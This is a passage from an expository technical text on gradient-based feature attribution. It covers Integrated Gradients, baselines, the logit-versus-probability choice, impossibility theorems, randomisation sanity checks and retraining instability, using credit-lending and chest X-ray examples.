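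Most of the axioms follow quickly from its formula. The derivatives depend only on the function, which gives implementation invariance. They are 0 everywhere for a feature that has no effect, and both differentiation and integration preserve weighted sums. Completeness takes one more step. Adding up the scores gives the rate at which the output changes along the line from the baseline to the input, and integrating that rate gives the total change:

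$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha} f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha = f(x) - f(x')$$

The same argument works for a curved path, and each path gives a different attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues cite Friedman's 2004 theorem that only path methods satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance together. They argue that the straight line is the only path that always preserves symmetry.

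Integrated Gradients is a natural choice, but not the only defensible one, because an average over several paths can satisfy the same axioms. Suppose a bank lends up to the smaller of two amounts, $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, and an applicant has values of 1 and 3. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first amount, which limits the loan. Shapley values, which are an average over paths, assign 1/2 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

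The guarantees also need a condition on the network. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) reports that Lerma and Lucas showed the original completeness claim is false in general. It holds if, for example, the output changes at a bounded rate and has a gradient at almost every point on the line. Symmetry can fail too. For the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along a kink, where no gradient exists. If the network computes the maximum as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and the software uses a slope of 0 at the kink, the two features get 0 and 1, even though they are symmetric. Real data seldom falls exactly on such a line, but a lender could not detect this fault by checking the total, because 0 and 1 still add up to the correct difference of 1.

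### One applicant, two baselines

The axioms don't determine which baseline to use. The table uses the lender's model from the previous section, $f = i - b - 1.5\min(m, 2)$, and compares the refused applicant with values of 3, 2 and 4 against two baselines, the approved applicant from that section and a typical refused applicant.

| Baseline (income, debt, missed payments) | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Total |
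|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved applicant (3, 1, 0) | 0 | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| Refused applicant (5, 4, 2) | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |

Her missed payments are the main reason in the first row but score 0 in the second, because the other applicant has already lost as many points for missed payments as the model can deduct. In the second row, her debt also counts in her favour. Both rows satisfy the axioms. Sarpong and Commey report that Sturmfels and colleagues found the same effect in practice, where switching from a baseline of zeros to one of average values can reverse the sign of most scores for the same model and input.

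Sarpong and Commey do not consider this a fault if the researcher states the baseline. That is reasonable for a researcher, but a refused applicant has no say in the comparison, and a lender could pick the baseline that produces the least awkward reasons. The lender should therefore fix the baseline before seeing the results and state the comparison in the letter. Averaging over 200 baseline applicants, as in the specification, makes the reasons depend less on any one of them, but the lender still chooses the group.

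Kindermans and colleagues, in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017), showed that a baseline can also change without anyone noticing. They added a constant $m$ to every input and changed the constant term of the network's first layer to cancel it:

$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the layer's weights and constant term. Every later layer receives the same numbers as before, so the original and adjusted networks make identical predictions and have identical gradients. In their tests on images of handwritten digits, Gradient × Input still gave different maps for the two networks. Integrated Gradients also gave different maps when the baseline was all zeros, but not when it was a black image, because the value for black shifts along with the data.

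The effect is just as easy to produce in credit data. Let the model be $f = 2i - 4$ and the applicant's income $i = 3$, so that her result is 2. If the bank instead records income as the difference $z$ from an average of 5, her income becomes −2 and the model becomes $2z + 6$, but her result is still 2. Gradient × Input changes from +6 to −4, and so does Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0, which now means average income instead of no income. Someone could choose the shift to make a particular feature look harmless. The property that *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients* calls affine scale invariance prevents this only if the bank converts the baseline together with the data. The specification should therefore describe the baseline in words, such as "no income", as well as in numbers.

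### Why predictions do not fix the gradient of a logit

Implementation invariance applies to networks that compute the same function, but a classifier's "function" could mean either its logits or its probabilities. Users act on the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that two models can have identical probabilities for every input but entirely different logit gradients.

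Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same quantity $g(x)$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax fraction by $\exp g(x)$, which cancels, so the probabilities don't change. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of $g$, and $g$ can be any differentiable function.

Two models each take two features, $a$ and $b$, and assign probabilities to two classes. The first model has logits $(3a, 0)$ and the second has $(5b, 5b - 3a)$. In both, the first logit exceeds the second by $3a$, so the models always give the same probabilities and $b$ never affects them. The gradient of the first logit with respect to $(a, b)$ is $(3, 0)$ in the first model and $(0, 5)$ in the second. In the second model, gradient attribution or Integrated Gradients applied to that logit would therefore give $b$ all the relevance.

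Explaining the logarithm of the class probability removes this ambiguity. Its gradient is

$$\nabla \log P_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_j P_j \nabla S_j$$

Anything added to every logit appears in both the first term and the weighted average, so it cancels. In both models, the log-probability of the first class has a gradient of $(3(1 - P_1), 0)$, so $a$ gets a nonzero score and $b$ gets 0. Srinivas and Fleuret make the equivalent point about the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log-probability.

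Log-probabilities still saturate. At $a = 1$, the first class has a probability of 0.95 and the gradient of its log-probability with respect to $a$ is 0.14, but at $a = 3$ that gradient is below 0.001. The difference between the two logits has a constant gradient of 3 and is also unaffected by the added function. The lender's specification uses such a difference. With more than two classes, the user must choose which alternative to compare with, since the features that separate pneumonia from a healthy lung may not separate it from tuberculosis.

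The repair also doesn't help when two models' probabilities are close but not identical. Srinivas and Fleuret report that loss gradients can differ widely even when the losses do not. For instance, adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000a)$ to an output changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10.

It is therefore puzzling that logit gradients in ordinary image classifiers often highlight the right object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also carry information about what images of each class look like. If $\exp S_c(x)$ is read as proportional to the joint probability of image $x$ and class $c$, and the classes are equally common, the logit's gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical of that class. To test this, they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra loss term that matched this implicit model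 to the data. The gradients became more structured and more explanatory, and weakening the match made them worse. One such network lost about six percentage points of accuracy.

If they are right, a map that outlines the lungs in an X-ray may only reflect that lungs are typical of X-rays labelled "pneumonia". Lungs are just as typical of X-rays labelled "healthy", so the outline does not necessarily show how the network tells the two apart.

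A dishonest supplier could also exploit this ambiguity. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), researchers altered VGG19, a standard image classifier, so that its logits depended strongly on one corner of the last pooling layer's grid. Its probabilities stayed the same, so an auditor who tested only the predictions would not have detected the change. The alteration badly distorted the heatmaps computed from logits but left those computed from probabilities unchanged.

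The choice between probabilities and log-probabilities matters less for a single gradient, because the two gradients differ only by the factor $P_c$, which is the same for every feature. This helps explain why preliminary tests with Grad-CAM in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) found few noticeable differences between them. Integrated Gradients can rank features differently for the two because $P_c$ varies along the path.

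The theoretically safer choice does not always do better on benchmarks. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that Grad-CAM and related methods tended to do better when explaining probabilities, while integration methods tended to do better with logits. For plain gradient methods, the better choice varied. Explaining a logit may work well in an honestly trained network, but a user who relies on one should also run the attribution on a logit difference and check whether the explanation stays the same.

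### The impossibility theorem

Many users care most about what would happen if a feature changed a little. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete and linear methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, cannot in general be used to determine this, so choosing the output and the baseline well is not enough.

Even with one feature, an attribution score can have the opposite sign from the gradient. Let $f(x) = 0.8x^2 - x$, with input 1 and baseline 0. Completeness requires a score of $f(1) - f(0) = -0.2$, whatever the method, but the gradient at 1 is +0.6. An adviser who lowered $x$ to 0.9 because the score was negative, hoping to increase the output, would reduce it from −0.2 to about −0.25. Raising $x$ to 1.1 would increase it to about −0.13. The score correctly gives the net change from 0 to 1, but the function falls and then rises over that interval.

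The theorem treats the user as someone testing a hypothesis about how the model responds when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its current value. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the attribution at this one input and applies a rule that maps it to a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis.

Bilodeau and colleagues judge the rule by its worst case. Specificity is the lowest probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, over all models that fit it. Sensitivity, here the statistical term and not the axiom, is the lowest probability of correctly rejecting the null, over all models that fit the alternative. A perfect rule scores 1 on both. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on both, and always rejecting the null scores 0 on specificity and 1 on sensitivity.

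The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline, or at least part of a baseline distribution, lies outside the range of $\delta$. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this last condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods recover the right answer for linear models.

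Linearity here differs slightly from the axiom above. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score must equal the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both satisfy this.

The construction combines any given behaviour near the input with any desired score. Linearity reduces the problem to one feature's own function, and completeness makes that feature's score equal to the function's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. The behaviour near the input fixes the output there, but the output at the baseline can take any value because the straight piece outside the range can have any slope. The slope can therefore be chosen so that the difference equals the desired score.

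For example, let the input be 1, the baseline 0 and $\delta$ 0.2, and join the outputs below with straight lines.

| | Output at 0 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.2 | Score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −1 |

Raising the feature helps in model A and hurts in model B, but both give it a score of 0.5. Let $r$ be the probability that the user's rule rejects "the output rises" when she sees 0.5. Under model A she keeps the true hypothesis with probability $1 - r$, so specificity is at most $1 - r$. Under model B she rejects the false one with probability $r$, so sensitivity is at most $r$. Together these give the bound

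$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

No rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better result than tossing a coin. The same holds for deciding whether the model responds to a feature at all, because a model that is flat in that feature and one that is steep in it can have the same attribution score.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP scores depend on the output at a distant baseline, so shrinking the range does not help them. The plain gradient does detect whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change, but it is no longer reliable when the change is large enough for the slope to vary along the way.

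### The theorem in trained networks

The theorem does not establish whether networks trained on real data behave like models A and B. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and on the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random starting points and drew 20 test examples. They examined the numerical features in the tables and a sample of ten pixels in the images.

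To find the correct answers, the researchers varied one feature at a time over 20 values, up to 10% of its range in either direction. In the recourse task, a method had to show whether raising the feature would give a higher average output than lowering it. In the spurious-feature task, it had to show whether the output reacted more strongly than in 80% of comparable trials on other examples. The researchers tried 40 cut-offs for each method's scores and plotted how many true and false alarms each one produced.

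| Method | Tabular data | Images |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Close to guessing in almost all tests | Close to guessing |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | Often close to guessing, and generally the worse of the two baselines | Close to guessing |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of minimum values | Often close to guessing | Close to guessing |
| Gradient | Much better than guessing on some tasks, no better on others | Close to guessing |
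| SmoothGrad | As for the gradient | Close to guessing |
| LIME | As for the gradient | Close to guessing |

The tabular results are more worrying for a lender, because the recourse task is close to what a refused applicant wants to know. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the simpler methods did better on tabular data because the networks were simple enough for the local slope to be a good guide. The image results are harder to apply to medicine, because changing one pixel usually has little effect and a radiologist would ask about a region. Failure on single pixels therefore does not show that the same methods fail on lesions.

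### Objections to the theorem

One objection is that the theorem concerns the worst case. A single problematic pair of models is enough to prove the bound, and a bank's training procedure may never produce one. The theorem indeed does not show that attributions are wrong half the time.

Models whose scores have the wrong sign are not especially rare, though. Bilodeau and colleagues also considered the family $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They proved that, for suitable baselines spread around 0, the score has the wrong sign for more than a quarter of the models. With $n = 2$ and a single baseline of 0, the sign is wrong when $a$ is between 0.5 and 1, which happens about 15% of the time. Together with the experiments, this is enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to use the scores as advice, but a particular bank cannot infer from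 it how often its own letters would mislead.

The bound may not apply if the bank knows more about its model. If it has built the network so that the output can only rise with income, models like B are impossible, but the bank then knows the direction of income's effect without any attribution. Limiting how fast the output can change is not enough, because the construction still works when the output changes slowly.

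The other objection is that attributions may serve a different purpose. In its letter, the lender explains which factors account for the difference between the applicant and people it narrowly approved. Integrated Gradients was designed for this: it divides the change in the model's output between the baseline and the applicant among the input features. The theorem does not contradict such an explanation, so the letter is defensible as long as the lender promises nothing about the effect of small changes.

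In practice, people do read scores as predictions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study in which Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to assess the entry criteria for cancer trials and took a value close to zero to mean that the criterion had no effect on the measured survival benefit. Under the theorem, a score of zero does not justify that conclusion. It would be equally unsafe to conclude from a score of zero that a hospital label on an X-ray or an applicant's postcode had no effect on a model's output.

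Sarpong and Commey take the theorem to show that disagreement between attribution methods is unavoidable, which is a different claim from the theorem's. Two complete and linear methods could agree perfectly and still leave the user unable to tell model A from model B.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. For spurious features, they pick $n$ random values within the range $\delta$ and conclude that the model responds if any output exceeds its resting level. Suppose the output cannot change faster than $L$ per unit of the feature, and a response counts if it reaches $\varepsilon$. The procedure never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real response with probability

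$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

provided that the edge of the range does not cut off part of the response. With $L = 1$, a range of 0.05 and a response of 0.01, five runs give a probability of 92% for one feature.

An evenly spaced grid does even better here. With one value in the middle of each third of the range, no point is more than 0.0084 from a tested value. The output can fall by at most 0.0084 over that distance, so at least one of the three runs must detect a response of 0.01. For an applicant who asks about a single debt, this takes far less computation than Integrated Gradients with 200 baselines and 50 steps.

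The number of runs needed grows exponentially when features may act together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 random runs give a detection rate of over 90%, while the grid needs $3^{10}$, or 59,049, for certainty. The grid is impractical for 100 pixels, and they prove that no other method of querying can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. The guarantee also depends on knowing $L$, which is difficult to bound tightly for a large network.

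A hospital can often avoid testing every combination of pixels by asking a narrower question. To find out whether a network uses the label in the corner of an X-ray, the hospital can replace the label with those of other hospitals, leave the rest of the film unchanged and compare the outputs. This answers the question for the labels tested. An attribution map can help by suggesting which part of the film to replace first.

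## Checking how attributions change when the model is randomised or retrained

The axioms describe a method's formula, so they cannot show how its scores behave on a trained network. Researchers test this by keeping the input fixed and changing the network. If they destroy what the network has learned, the attribution should change. If they retrain the network and it predicts equally well, most users would expect roughly the same attribution. Common methods often fail one or both tests, although the fault is not always in the method.

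### Randomising the weights or the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two randomisation tests because they thought researchers relied too much on how convincing a map looked. The weight test needs one trained network and one input:

1. Compute the attribution with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the logits, with random numbers and compute the attribution for the same class again.
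3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. Compare each new attribution with the original.

The tester can also randomise one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained, to find which layers the attribution depends on.

For the label test, the tester shuffles the labels of the training data, so that a healthy lung may be labelled "pneumonia". The tester then trains a second network of the same design on the shuffled data. This network can only memorise the labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained their networks to over 95% accuracy on shuffled data, but the networks did no better than guessing on new images. If a method gives the same maps for the second network as for the original, its maps cannot explain how scans relate to diagnoses. The label test takes much more computation than the weight test. According to *Looking deeper into interpretable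 deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), memorising random labels takes a long time and needs specially chosen training settings.

The tests need a measure of how similar two attributions are. Spearman rank correlation compares the order in which they rank the features, and is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of matching patches in two images, and is 1 for identical images.

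### Which methods passed

Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on Inception v3, which classifies everyday photographs, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and clothing. They ran the label test only on the smaller networks. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's. The maps from the two failing methods hardly changed even when every weight was random. In the label test, Guided Backpropagation's map changed, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

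The results for Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. In one example, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. The correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Multiplying by the input explains most of this. Suppose a white digit covers 20% of an image and the other 80% is black, with the value 0. Gradient × Input gives every black pixel a score of 0, whatever the network. If two networks have completely unrelated gradients, the rank correlation of their absolute scores in a large image is still

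$$\frac{3z}{3z + (1-z)^2}$$

where $z$ is the share of black pixels. With $z = 0.8$ this is 0.98, while the correlation of the signed scores is 0. Someone looking at two such maps would see the same digit twice.

The same thing can happen to the imaginary lender that explains refusals with Integrated Gradients. The method calculates each score by multiplying by the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline value, so a factor tends to get a large score even from a random network if her value is far from the baseline. The lender should therefore compare signed scores when it runs the test against 20 random networks.

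### Maps that follow the edges in an image

Adebayo and colleagues found that the failed maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model.

A single layer of a network can produce this effect. For example, a row of eight pixels with the values 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 has its only edge between the fourth and fifth pixels. Each unit applies a ReLU to $a$ times one pixel plus $b$ times its right-hand neighbour, and the output is the sum of all the units. The table shows the gradient for two unrelated pairs of weights $a$ and $b$, excluding the ends of the row.

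| Weights $(a, b)$ | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 | Pixel 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, −0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The gradient at a pixel depends on the weights and on which nearby units are active. Where the brightness is uniform, neighbouring units are either all active or all inactive, so the gradient stays the same from pixel to pixel and changes only around the edge. Adebayo and colleagues derive the same result for a layer with 3 × 3 filters and suggest that something similar may happen when layers are stacked.

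In a deep network, the ordinary gradient also passes through the randomised upper layers, where positive and negative signals mix and can break up the pattern. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative signals, which is probably why more of the pattern survives. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, who found that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs its input, under certain conditions even with random weights. A Guided Backpropagation map of a chest X-ray could therefore show crisp ribs and lung borders whatever the network had learned, and a clinician could easily mistake them for evidence.

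### The task can decide the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the images may cause a method to fail the randomisation test. If a picture contains a single digit on an empty background, a random network may respond mainly to the digit, just as a trained one does. A correct map would then outline the digit for both networks, so the similarity of the two maps would not show whether the method works.

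They therefore designed tasks in which the trained network needs only part of the image. In one, they erased the bottom half of each digit with 50% probability and trained a network to recognise the digits. For an intact digit, this network's Guided Backpropagation map clearly differed from a random network's. In another task, an image could contain a rectangle or a circle as well as a digit. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, each with 99% accuracy, and the maps highlighted whichever object the network had to classify. Guided Backpropagation also passed the test on pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label.

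These results refute the general claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model. But they come from example maps that Yona and Greenfeld compared by eye, and they cover only that method and the plain gradient. A user whose images resemble the ones on which the method failed still can't tell a trained network's map from a random network's. A hospital may be in this position, since chest X-rays all show one large subject in much the same place.

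Yona and Greenfeld suggest using constructed tasks to compare methods for a particular purpose. A hospital could add a small marker at a random position to half of its X-rays, train a copy of its network to detect the marker, and check whether the attribution map highlights it. The hospital would know in advance what the map should highlight, which it would not know for pneumonia.

### Why noise does well in the weight test

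Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the weight test can rank methods in the opposite order to an occlusion test, which blurs the highest-scoring patches and measures how far the output falls. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Guided Backpropagation did worse than the gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients in the weight test, but clearly beat all three in the occlusion test.

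Part of the explanation is in the formula for SSIM, which multiplies two fractions for each pair of matching patches. The first compares the average values of the patches. The second compares their patterns:

$$\frac{2c + k}{v_1 + v_2 + k}$$

Here $c$ is the covariance of the two patches, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are their variances, and $k$ is a small constant. If one map is pure noise, $c$ is about 0, so the fraction is also close to 0. Two maps of random noise therefore get a nearly perfect score in a test that rewards low similarity. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may be part of why the plain gradient scores well.

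Another part of the explanation is that randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones working as trained. If the lower layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, no layer above them can, so a faithful map gives the grass a low score before and after randomisation. Some networks also contain skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, and found that its new logits still correlated strongly with the old ones, so a faithful explanation of the output should not change much either.

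Strongly active units also tend to remain important under random weights. Suppose a neuron receives signals from two groups of units of equal size, and every unit in the strong group is at least $K$ times as active as any unit in the weak group. If random weights happen to make the strong group's total contribution positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it with a probability of at most

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arctan K}{\pi}$$

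For $K = 10$ this is about 3%. An image region that strongly activates the lower layers will therefore usually keep a high score when the layers above are random.

### What a pass or a fail justifies

If an attribution stays the same after all of a network's learned weights are randomised, it should not be used as evidence of what the network learned from its data. Before rejecting the method, the tester should check that the network's outputs changed and that the comparison included the signs of the attribution values. The result applies only to the task and network tested, as Yona and Greenfeld's experiments show.

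A pass justifies much less, because it shows only that the attribution depends on the weights in some way, which is also true of a useless method that turns the weights into noise. Sarpong and Commey likewise warn that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative. Binder and colleagues conclude that the similarity score should be used only to decide whether randomisation had an effect, so a similarity of 0.1 is no better than 0.3 if both are below the threshold.

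Researchers still use the score for ranking. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the test's published shortcomings but still uses it to compare configurations of its own method. It randomises the last three layers of an image classifier and says that the configuration with the lowest similarity performs "best".

Binder and colleagues suggest repairing the test either by measuring change only in the parts of the input the network responds to or by excluding whatever reaches the output through skip connections. They concede that these repairs are hard to define formally or must be adapted to each architecture, so the same test would no longer work for every network.

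A hospital or bank can meet most of the criticisms with a more modest version of the test. The tester randomises every layer, confirms that the new outputs are unrelated to the old ones, compares signed scores against a threshold fixed in advance, and adds a constructed task with a known answer. If the method uses random samples, as SmoothGrad does, the tester should also run it twice on the trained network, because low similarity to the random network's attributions means little if two runs on the same network also disagree. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) included such a repeat when it tested methods that remove features instead of taking gradients, and found that they reliably passed. The plain gradient gives identical scores on every run, so the tester has to change the input slightly to expose its noise.

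### Correlated features and retrained models

Retraining, unlike randomisation, produces a usable network, often with the same accuracy as the original but different weights, because training starts from random weights and can reach many different solutions. If a lender retrains its model every month, the reasons in its letters to applicants may change even though its decisions hardly do.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that this is unavoidable when features are correlated. They state three requirements for a ranking of features by importance:

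- Faithful: if a model's attribution scores put one feature above another, so does the ranking.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

These words have different meanings here than before. "Complete" is unrelated to whether scores add up, "stable" refers to changes in the model rather than the input, and "faithful" means faithful to the scores, which could misrepresent the model.

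Take a credit model with two features, gross income $x_1$ and take-home pay $x_2$. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.99. Two rounds of training produce

$$f_A = 0.8x_1 + 0.2x_2, \qquad f_B = 0.2x_1 + 0.8x_2$$

The outputs differ by $0.6(x_1 - x_2)$, which has a standard deviation of about 0.085, compared with about 1 for the outputs. The models therefore give almost the same outputs, and the models are equally accurate if both features predict repayment equally well. The table shows the Integrated Gradients scores for an applicant who is one standard deviation below average on both features, with the average applicant as the baseline.

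| Model | Gross income | Take-home pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.8 | −0.2 | −1 |
| B | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1 |

If an attribution method's scores put two features in one order for model A and the opposite order for model B, no ranking of the features can be complete, stable and faithful. A complete ranking must put one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so it contradicts the scores for either A or B and is not faithful. This proof works for any attribution method and any number of features, as long as two such models exist.

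### How much the theorem proves

The three researchers have no institutional affiliation and published their work as a preprint. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The check confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but not that a bank's retrained models will ever disagree.

Correlation between two features is not enough to make retrained models rank them in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues claim that opposite orders are inevitable at any correlation above zero, provided that training is random and treats the features alike, but their argument also requires the features to be interchangeable in the data. If one of two correlated features predicts repayment much better, most training runs will rank it first. Their own test on 32,581 consumer loans supports this, since all three correlated pairs kept their order, including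 age and length of credit history, which had a correlation of 0.86.

It is unclear how different two features must be for their order to be reliable. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the features' true effects, the order flipped 48% of the time according to one table in the preprint and never according to another. The preprint also misstates the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as proof that a method cannot be both complete (its scores sum to the change in output from a baseline) and linear, even though Integrated Gradients is both.

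The experiments mostly use SHAP with boosted trees, which are models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees, but some of the results should still concern lenders. In a simulation with five income features, 43.2% of 6,602 refused applicants got a different main reason depending on which of 25 models was used to explain the refusal. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one pair of correlated features whose ranking differed in more than 10% of the retrained models.

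The results closest to gradient methods come from 20 small neural networks trained on a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements of cell nuclei. With SHAP scores, 87% of the 435 pairs of measurements had flip rates above 10%. SHAP's sampling noise explains little of this, because only 11% of pairs flipped that often when the researchers repeated the calculation on a fixed network. The proof covers Integrated Gradients, but the preprint reports no measurements for it, and the SHAP rate may not apply.

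A change in attributions after retraining does not make the original explanation wrong. If the lender used model A to refuse the applicant, model A's attribution scores correctly show how it weighted her gross income and take-home pay, and EU law requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied". But the lender can't conclude from those scores that gross income matters more than take-home pay for repaying loans, or promise that the explanation will be the same under next month's model.

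The lender can avoid the problem in this example by treating the two features as a single factor, "income", which scores −1 in both models. Its specification already does this for income and debt-to-income ratio. To find other unstable pairs, the lender can retrain the network several times and count how often each pair changes order. If each order is equally likely, five networks will all agree about 6% of the time, and ten will all agree about 0.2% of the time.

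### Eight saliency methods on chest X-rays

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested whether saliency maps locate disease and how the maps change when the model is randomised or retrained. They used two public sets of chest X-rays, one of 10,675 images with outlines of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and one of 14,863 with boxes drawn around pneumonia. The eight methods they tested included a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients and XRAI, which builds on Integrated Gradients but scores regions instead of pixels.

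To measure localisation, they treated each pixel's score as a prediction of whether it lies inside the marked area. They then calculated the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every pixel inside the marked area scores higher than every pixel outside. They compared the maps with the average of all the marked areas in the training and validation images, which is the same for every patient, and with a network trained specifically to find the disease.

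| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the marked areas | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI located disease better than the average area, which does not depend on the patient's own X-ray. SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients located pneumonia better when applied to a network with random weights than when applied to the trained one.

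For the weight test, Arun and colleagues set a threshold suited to the images by averaging the SSIM of 50 random pairs of maps, each pair made by the same method for different X-rays. A method passed if the SSIM between its maps before and after randomising the whole network was below this threshold. They measured repeatability by comparing maps from two separately trained networks of the same design, and reproducibility by comparing maps from networks of two different designs. For both, the lower of their two pass marks was an SSIM of 0.5. The table lists the result for pneumothorax first, then pneumonia.

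| Method | Locates disease better than the average area | Weight test | Repeatability above 0.5 | Reproducibility above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No / No | Fail / Pass | No / No | No / No |
| SmoothGrad | No / No | Fail / Pass | No / No | No / No |
| Integrated Gradients | No / No | Fail / Fail | No / No | No / No |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | No / No | Fail / Pass | No / No | No / No |
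| Grad-CAM | No / No | Pass / Pass | No / Yes | No / Yes |
| XRAI | Yes / Yes | Fail / Fail | Yes / Yes | No / Yes |
| Guided Backpropagation | No / No | Pass / Pass | No / Yes | No / No |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No / No | Pass / Pass | Yes / Yes | No / Yes |

No method passed every test. XRAI was best at locating disease and gave the most consistent maps, but it failed the weight test on both datasets. Guided Backpropagation passed on both, contrary to the 2018 result, while the plain gradient failed on one. The pass rule may account for some of this. Noisy gradient maps of two different patients probably have little in common, which sets a very low threshold, whereas Guided Backpropagation maps show similar anatomy for every patient, which sets a higher one. If a supplier says its method "passed the randomisation test", a hospital should ask which threshold was used.

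In the retraining comparisons, which test gradient methods directly, SmoothGrad's maps from two networks of the same design had an SSIM of only 0.18 for pneumothorax and 0.27 for pneumonia. XRAI's maps scored 0.64 and 0.84. Networks trained to locate disease scored 0.98 and 0.80, but the 0.98 may overstate their consistency, because a pneumothorax usually fills a small part of the image and two mostly empty masks are similar by default. Each comparison used only two trained networks.

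A map can localise disease poorly and still be faithful, because the network may rely on something outside the marked area. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Likewise, two networks may give different maps because they use different parts of the image. Arun and colleagues do show that these maps are a poor way to find the disease, and they recommend training a network to locate it if the clinician needs its location.

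Clinicians may not notice these problems. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which eye specialists rated Guided Backpropagation highly, and another in which clinicians did no better with saliency maps than with the model's prediction alone.

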